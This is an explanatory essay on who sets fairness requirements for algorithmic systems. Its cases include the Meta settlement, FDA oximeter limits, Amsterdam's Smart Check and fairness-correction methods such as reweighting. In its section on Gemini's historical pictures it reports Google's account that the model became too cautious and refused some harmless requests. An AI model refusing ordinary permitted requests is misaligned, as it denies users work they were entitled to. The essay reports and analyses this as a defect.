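Public authorities act under statutes and can bind companies that would rather set their own requirements. They seldom set a numeric limit on a disparity, but the US Justice Department agreed on one with Meta. The department sued on 21 June 2022, alleging that Meta's system for housing ads breached the Fair Housing Act, and obtained a settlement six days later (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices*, 2023).

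An advertiser on Meta's platforms chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms then select which members of it see the ad. According to the Justice Department, this selection made the audience that saw an ad differ by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity from the audience eligible to see it. Meta built the Variance Reduction System to reduce these differences, and in January 2023 Meta and the department agreed on targets that Meta had to meet in stages. By the end of that year, the variance between the two audiences had to be at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of the housing ads covered, and at most 10% by estimated race or ethnicity for 81.0% of them.

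The variance is roughly the share of the actual audience that would have to be replaced to match the make-up of the eligible audience. Suppose the eligible audience is 70% white, 15% Black and 15% Hispanic, and the people who see the ad are 79% white, 6% Black and 15% Hispanic. Replacing 9% of the viewers would correct the mix, so the ad is within the limit. Yet Black users' share of the actual audience is only two fifths of their share of the eligible audience. A limit on the total difference can therefore permit a large loss for a small group. The target also allowed nearly one ad in five to exceed the limit for race or ethnicity.

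An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, used aggregated data from Meta to calculate the variance for each ad and then the share of ads within the limits. Race had to be estimated from surnames and places of residence, so Guidehouse used artificial data to examine how much the results depended on the cut-offs in that estimate. It also examined the effect of the noise added to protect users' privacy.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that the reviewer, Guidehouse, found the system compliant in July 2023. Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. The National Association of Realtors says the agreed period of court oversight and regular reviews ends on 27 June 2026. A settlement thus sets a requirement precisely but temporarily, and this one did not bind other advertising companies.

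The agreed measure also uses the advertiser's target audience as its baseline. If the advertiser chose a skewed audience, Meta can meet the requirement by matching it exactly.

Public authorities can also change their minds. In 2022 the Justice Department wanted Meta to measure its audiences by race and adjust its system accordingly. In 2026, under a different administration, it opposed Colorado's first AI law partly because the law would lead companies to do much the same. If a company defines correct behaviour by the government's current view, its system may count as defective after an election. But governments make such changes in public, and courts and legislatures can resist them, whereas a company can quietly change an internal policy.

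### Accuracy limits for pulse oximeters

A regulator that approves products can set a requirement for a whole industry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed one for pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen level in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests. When the oximeter showed between 92% and 96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A patient whose reading is too high may not get oxygen in time.

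The FDA's 2013 guidance asked manufacturers to test at least ten people, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, had dark skin. For most finger devices, the root mean square error had to be no more than three percentage points. This figure is the square root of the average squared error, and it combines a consistent error in one direction with random error:

error² = bias² + random error²

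Suppose a device has a random error of two points for everybody, no bias for 85% of the people tested, and a bias of three points for the 15% with dark skin. Its overall error is √(0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 13), or about 2.3 points, so it passes. For the people with dark skin, the error is √13, or about 3.6 points, which would fail.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would close this gap. It proposed testing devices on at least 150 people, at least a quarter of them with dark skin, and setting a separate limit on how much the bias may vary with skin tone. The limit is 1.5 percentage points when the true oxygen level is above 85%, and 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The device in the example would exceed the 1.5-point limit.

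The FDA's draft guidance is the most complete requirement discussed here, because it fixes the measure, the largest acceptable gap and the people on whom manufacturers must test. But it has no force as a draft. Even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation, though a manufacturer that departs from it has to satisfy the agency in some other way. The guidance also would not remove older devices from hospitals.

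Critics can dispute these limits. The looser one applies at low oxygen levels, where patients are in most danger, presumably because the devices are less accurate there. The tests also use healthy volunteers, and a device may perform worse on a cold or very ill patient. But with a numerical limit, a critic can at least argue for 2.5 points instead of 3.5, which is impossible when a regulator asks only for "appropriate" accuracy.

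### The government as a buyer

Like any customer, a government can also set requirements for what it buys. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

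The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement procedures. Contracts must include the principles, and agencies can charge a vendor the cost of removing its model if the vendor breaches them and fails to correct the problem. Vendors can comply partly by disclosing documents such as their system prompts, specifications and test results, so a public document like the Model Spec may help a vendor win contracts.

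The order contains no measure of neutrality and no limit. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings when it generated images. Accuracy settles that case, but not what a model should draw when asked for a picture of a doctor. Images that match the current make-up of the profession meet a statistical standard, and an even mix of men and women may meet a moral one. Danks and London would say that each is biased by the other's standard. Choosing between them requires the kind of judgement that the order is meant to keep out.

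A buyer also has narrower authority than a legislature. The order covers only what federal agencies buy, so it would not apply to the lender's model. But a vendor may not want to maintain separate versions for the government and everybody else, in which case the purchasing rule affects people who had no part in the purchase. The order's defenders can answer that a government should not have to pay for products it considers slanted, and that vendors remain free to sell different versions elsewhere.

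### Standards that fix a process

Companies that want a less political source of requirements may turn to technical standards. Committees of experts write these, and organisations adopt them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. Two recent standards deal directly with bias. IEEE 7003-2024, from an international engineering association, covers how to identify the people a system may affect, check whether the data represent them, assess risks and record the decisions in a "bias profile". ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, covers ways to treat unwanted bias in systems that classify cases or predict numbers, from the first requirements to operation.

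Neither standard sets a fairness measure or a maximum gap for all systems. A lender could follow either one carefully, choose equal opportunity, and keep its 30-point gap in approvals, while another lender could follow the same standard and choose demographic parity. A refused applicant who reads that a model complies with IEEE 7003 therefore has evidence about how its developers worked, but learns very little about the result.

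This is probably the right limit for a general standard. No single measure would suit loans, face searches and pedestrian detectors, and the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues rule out requiring all the measures at once. A process standard is still useful because it leaves a record of who chose the measure, when and why. Ferreira and colleagues found that most of the requirements in the Brazilian project lacked such a record.

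### The people affected

Many of the lender's mistakes harm applicants, which gives them a claim to help decide which mistakes it should avoid. An organisation can survey them, hold workshops in which they work through example cases, convene a jury of citizens, or give their representatives a vote. These methods differ in how much power they give applicants. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Fernando Delgado and colleagues, 2023), based on a review of 80 papers and interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners, found that most projects consulted people without letting them shape the main decisions. OpenAI gathers public views on the Model Spec, but its own staff approve the text.

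*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers trained one model on the resulting principles and another on principles that Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, and the two models were about equally good at language and mathematics.

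The result suggests that public involvement need not make a model worse. It is weaker evidence that the public produced a fairer model, because the researchers compared only one pair of models on one main test of bias. They also chose whom to invite, removed some proposals, and reworded others so they could be used in training.

The participants disagreed, which is the usual objection to this approach. Some wanted the chatbot to put the common good first, and others individual liberty. The researchers favoured proposals with support in both main opinion groups, scoring each proposal by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 900 members and the other 100. A rule supported by 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one has 83% support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A rule with 60% support in each group ranks higher, at 0.36. This method protects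 the smaller group from being outvoted, but it tends to leave out the most divisive questions, which may include the choice of a fairness measure.

A vote on that choice may not produce a winner. For example, the lender's applicants might fall into three equal groups, which rank three possible requirements as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 1 | Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates | Single threshold |
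| Camp 2 | Equal approval rates | Single threshold | Equal opportunity |
| Camp 3 | Single threshold | Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates |

Two of the three camps prefer equal opportunity to equal approval rates, two prefer equal approval rates to a single threshold, and two prefer a single threshold to equal opportunity. Whichever requirement the lender adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century. If the lender puts the requirements to a vote two at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes determines which requirement wins.

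Disagreement among applicants is a poor reason to leave them out, however. Developers, lenders and governments disagree too, and nobody thinks that should cost them their say. Applicants can also contribute information as well as votes. Before the lender's staff began marking seasonal income as unstable, a fruit picker could have told the lender that seasonal work is often dependable from year to year. That information would have improved the specification whichever measure the lender chose.

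### Whose intention counts

A developer may be right that a system is "working as intended" and still not have answered the complaint. The table applies five possible requirements to the lender's model.

| Who might want it | Requirement | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender | At most one approved loan in five goes unpaid | One in five | Yes |
| Applicants who would repay | An equal chance of approval in both groups | 80% and 80% | Yes |
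| An authority that applies the four-fifths rule to loans | A ratio of approval rates of at least 0.8 | 0.5 | No |
| Campaigners for group B | Equal approval rates | 60% and 30% | No |
| A debt charity | Equal shares of unaffordable loans among people who would not repay | 30% and 8.6% | No |

The model works as the lender intended, but concluding that it therefore has no defect assumes that only the lender's intention counts.

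The assumption can fail even between a business and its own customers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a business that instructs the model to argue against affirmative action. A person who then asks for the model's view gets a one-sided answer. OpenAI generally allows businesses this freedom, but it acknowledges that the person may not know about the instruction. The person may therefore be misled even though the model is working as OpenAI and the business intended.

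The parties with a stake in the requirement differ in what they have authority over. A legislature, or a court applying discrimination law, can forbid a requirement whatever the lender intended. Within the law, the lender has a strong claim to choose the requirement because it is accountable and bears the losses. A developer's documentation is good evidence of what the developer promised its customers, but applicants never agreed to it. Applicants usually cannot set the requirement, but their complaints are evidence that it may be wrong, and the lender cannot reliably get some of that evidence elsewhere.

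The chain of command in the Model Spec suggests a practical way to handle such conflicts by ranking the sources in advance. The lender could put legal limits first, its own stated requirement second, and a default third for cases that neither covers. The default could be, for instance, that any gap of more than five percentage points in true positive rates counts as a defect until somebody justifies it. The default matters most because, without it, the model's existing behaviour would stand in those cases.

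An outsider can then check the claim that the program is "working as intended". The lender would have to produce a written statement of the intention, and show that someone entitled to set it did so before the dispute and that it covered the groups concerned. If the lender can do this and the requirement is lawful, the program is not at fault, and the complaint should be about the requirement. If nobody considered the groups, then nobody intended the disparity or decided to accept it, so "working as intended" means only that the program ran.

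Some lawful requirements will still conflict even when people have stated them clearly. If the campaigners want equal approval rates and the lender wants to limit unpaid loans, the lender will normally prevail because it controls the money. That explains why the lender's requirement is in force, but the campaigners can still reasonably argue for a different one.

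## Changing the system and checking the result

Once the people responsible for a system accept that a disparity is a defect, they have six main choices, some of which they can combine:

- Change the target, if the model predicts the wrong thing, as the hospital algorithm did.
- Collect more or better data, if the records for one group are sparse or unreliable. This is slow and costs money, but it can help one group without harming another.
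- Reweight the training data, so that some past cases count for more than others.
- Set a separate threshold for each group. This is the most direct way to reach a chosen rate, but it is often unlawful in the United States when the groups are races or sexes.
- Withdraw the system.
- Keep the system as it is and record why.

### Two ways to reach a ratio of 0.8

Suppose the lender has to raise its ratio of approval rates from 0.5 to 0.8, the level in the four-fifths rule. It could approve 480 people in group B instead of 300, or cut approvals in group A from 600 to 375. The table shows the best possible result in each case, assuming the lender knows exactly who would repay when it chooses whose decisions to change.

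| | Now | Raise group B to 480 | Cut group A to 375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Precision in group B | 80% | 62.5% | 80% |
| True positive rate, group A | 80% | 80% | 62.5% |
| True positive rate, group B | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Good borrowers with a loan | 720 | 780 | 615 |
| Unpaid loans | 180 | 300 | 60 |

Only 300 people in group B would repay, so at least 180 of the 480 loans would go unpaid. The lender already approves 240 of those 300, so at most 60 of the 180 extra loans would be repaid. If it picked the extra borrowers at random from those it now refuses, only about 15 would repay.

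The other 120 or more would get loans they can't afford. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) connects this kind of harm with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Equal approval rates may be a useful sign that a lender treats two groups alike, but a lender that aims for equal rates can reach them by harming the group they were supposed to help.

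Cutting group A's approvals gives nobody in group B a loan. At least 105 people in group A who would have repaid lose their loans, or about 180 if the lender chooses whom to drop at random. The ratio is the same as before, 0.8, because it doesn't show which group's rate has changed.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers know this problem from debates about equality. Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection, which Weerts and colleagues summarise, starts from the fact that we can make people equal by making the better-off worse off, without benefiting anyone else. If equality is valuable in itself, that change is an improvement in one way, which many people find absurd.

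Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many methods for correcting models narrow the gap between groups by making results worse for the better-off group. These methods typically require a small gap and otherwise preserve as much accuracy as they can. Improving results for the worse-off group is often hard with the data available, but developers can always lower the other group's results. In one of the paper's examples, a cancer screening program finds 90% of cancers in one group and 75% in another. Its developers could close the gap by finding only 75% in both, but more people in the first group would then die without anyone in the second being saved.

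One reply to the levelling-down objection is that some benefits are scarce, so one person's loss is another's gain. The correction that Obermeyer and colleagues simulated, for example, redistributed places from healthier patients to sicker ones. Loans are different, because refusing someone in group A does not create a loan for someone in group B.

Another reply is that unequal service is itself a harm, because it signals that one group matters less. That may justify some loss, but anyone who makes this argument should be able to show who loses and how much. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that researchers seldom measure or report this. A temporary loss for everyone can also be worth accepting if it pressures a company to find a better solution, though pausing a face search does this only if somebody is working on the replacement.

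Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of a maximum gap between groups. If the lender requires a true positive rate of at least 80% in both groups, cutting group A's approvals to 375 would not meet the requirement. A minimum rate does not guarantee equality, since one group could be at 80% and the other at 99%. A lender may therefore want to limit the gap as well.

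### What reweighting does

Reweighting looks gentler than changing thresholds, because the developer leaves every record as it is and changes only how much it counts in training. In the usual method, the weight of each record is

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. If the lender knew the outcomes for all 2,000 applicants, the weights in group A would be 0.75 for good borrowers and 1.375 for bad risks, and the weights in group B would be 1.5 for good borrowers and 0.79 for bad risks. The 600 good borrowers in group A would then count as 450, and so would the 300 in group B. The model would therefore learn from weighted data in which 45% of each group repays.

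*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) points out that reweighting pushes a model towards equal approval rates, though a developer may choose it to equalise error rates. The paper gives the size of this push for logistic regression, a common type of model, when group membership is one of the inputs. In the loan example, an applicant with a true 75% chance of repaying would score about 62% in group A and about 85% in group B.

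Ionescu and colleagues simulated the effect of reweighting on medical predictions, using invented data in which every label was correct. They ran the simulation 3,000 times, with 10,000 people each time. In one scenario, the minority made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Before reweighting, the model missed a smaller share of cases in the minority than in the majority. Reweighting cut that gap from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three quarters of the reduction came from missing more of the minority's cases. The share missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a team that checked only accuracy and the gap would have judged the change a success.

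Reweighting harms a small group most because it pulls each group towards the overall rate, which is mostly the majority's rate. The pattern held for six types of model, including a decision tree that had almost no gap in that scenario until reweighting created one of 4.3 points.

These results depend on the labels being right. If doctors have failed to diagnose many cases in the minority group, the group will seem healthier than it is, and reweighting may partly correct this error. A developer therefore needs to know why the groups differ before choosing this method.

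Other methods change the records. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, relabel some people in the favoured group who had good outcomes as members of the other group, until group and outcome are uncorrelated. Across ten standard tasks, this method and a refinement of it roughly halved three common measures of disparity and raised the true positive rate of the less favoured groups by an average of 17.5%. In the loan data, the simple version would relabel 273 of the 600 good borrowers in group A. But the lender's model does not take group membership as an input, so the relabelling would not change any decisions.

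### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on a system that assessed real people. When residents apply for welfare, a caseworker decides which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. In more than half of these investigations, they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to make that selection. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of real errors and avoid bias.

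The city had reason to be careful, because a national algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not sex or nationality. It also gave its code to journalists and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, published the methods and figures. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story behind them.

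The city wanted to spread the harm of wrongful investigations equally across groups, so it chose a fairness measure that compared the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
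| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. The gap is wider for the false positive rate in the third row. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, those who were non-Dutch were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. On the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse. These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation, and with base rates that far apart, the measures were bound to conflict.

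The labels were also doubtful. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so any prejudice among caseworkers could have affected whom they investigated and what they recorded. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

When the city tried the model on recent applications in 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city responded by reweighting past applicants. Among those who had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the opposite among those who had not. The next table shows which groups the model wrongly flagged more often at each stage.

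| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The city had corrected only for nationality. According to Lighthouse Reports, reweighting also widened an existing gap between parents and other applicants, and made flags wrong even more often for Dutch people than for non-Dutch people. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had warned that equal results by nationality could hide unfair treatment of groups such as women with a migration background.

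### The objections and the pilot

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 members representing people on welfare. One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled that they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" In March 2022, before the city had found the bias against migrants, the council advised the city to stop the project. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk and thought the system would use too much personal data for the few irregularities it would find. It also objected to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

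That response improved the model but did not address the council's main objection, which was to scoring applicants at all. The elected city council also had little say, because it learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chose cases better than staff did. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Employees still checked each flag and made the final decisions. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations than before, was hardly any better at finding real problems, and now tended to wrongly flag the groups it had previously favoured.

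The city's summary is more favourable, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The first two claims conflict with the journalists' findings. The journalists' account deserves more weight because Lighthouse Reports published its data, while the city's summary gives no figures. However, the journalists relied on totals the city had calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

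Both accounts may be right about bias. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men. Women would then be 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. The pilot could reveal a worrying pattern but may have had too few applicants to confirm it.

Nobody established why the pattern reversed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because over half of the training cases warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have been too strong for the new applicants, or they may have differed from earlier ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced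 the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project manager had wanted to continue testing for about another 12 months. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

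Stopping was consistent with the requirement the city had set. But it returned applicants to caseworkers who, by the city's measurements, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch people, as the model had in the pilot. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times. The effects of withdrawing a system should be measured like those of any other change.

### Gemini's historical pictures

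Image generators often repeat stereotypes from their training pictures, for instance by drawing nearly every doctor as a white man. Google had tuned its Gemini assistant to show a range of people. The correction worked where the company wanted it, but it also affected requests for historical figures. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got some pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Other requests produced similarly false pictures of Vikings, popes and America's founders.

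Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people on 22 February 2024, about three weeks after launching the feature. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote on the company's blog that Google had got it wrong. He explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where it clearly should not, and that the model had separately become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Someone who asks for football players may want a variety of people, but someone who asks for a particular kind of person or a historical scene should get what they asked for. Google began restoring pictures of people in August, first for paying customers.

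By Google's own account, this was a defect. Showing a range of people was a defensible aim for open requests, but the tuning lacked a necessary exception. Removing the tuning would have fixed the images of soldiers but brought back the stereotyped images of doctors. A useful test would therefore have included both open and historical requests, with a separate pass mark for each. Google did not publish its tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it left out historical requests or saw the results and released the feature anyway.

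### A procedure for checking a change

Both cases suggest checking more than the disparity that prompted the change:

1. Write the requirement before making the change. Include a minimum rate for each group, the largest acceptable gap, and the cases that the change must leave alone, such as historical pictures.
2. Test the finished system on new data from the people it will be used on. If a team tries twenty sets of weights and keeps the one with the smallest gap, part of that result is luck, and the same data cannot reveal how much.
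3. Calculate every measure for every group, including combinations such as migrant women, and compare each rate with its value before the change. A gap that closed because one group's results got worse will then be visible.
4. Run the old process and the new one on the same cases where possible, and examine the decisions that differ.
5. Agree beforehand who will decide what happens if the system fails, and repeat the test after release.

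The third step produces many results. Even eight groupings and four measures make 32 comparisons, and a few will look bad by chance. The written requirement should specify which comparisons determine whether the system passes. The team can treat the others as warnings to follow up with more data.

Suppose the lender requires a precision of at least 80% and a true positive rate of at least 80% in each group. Raising group B's approvals to 480 fails the first condition, and cutting group A's to 375 fails the second. Adding rent records, as in the earlier example, meets both, with 280 good borrowers among group B's 350 approvals. But group B's true positive rate is then 93%, 13 points above group A's. If the lender had also set a maximum gap of five points, the system with rent records would fail, unless the records also helped good borrowers in group A.

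Adding a minimum ratio of 0.8 to the two minimum rates would make the requirement impossible to meet. With 300 good borrowers in group B, a precision of 80% allows at most 375 approvals there, while a true positive rate of 80% in group A requires at least 480 approvals. Even a lender that could foresee every repayment would therefore reach a ratio of at most 0.78. If the lender keeps the version with rent records, it should record this calculation, the remaining gaps, the alternatives it rejected, the name of the person who accepted the result, and a date for the next test.
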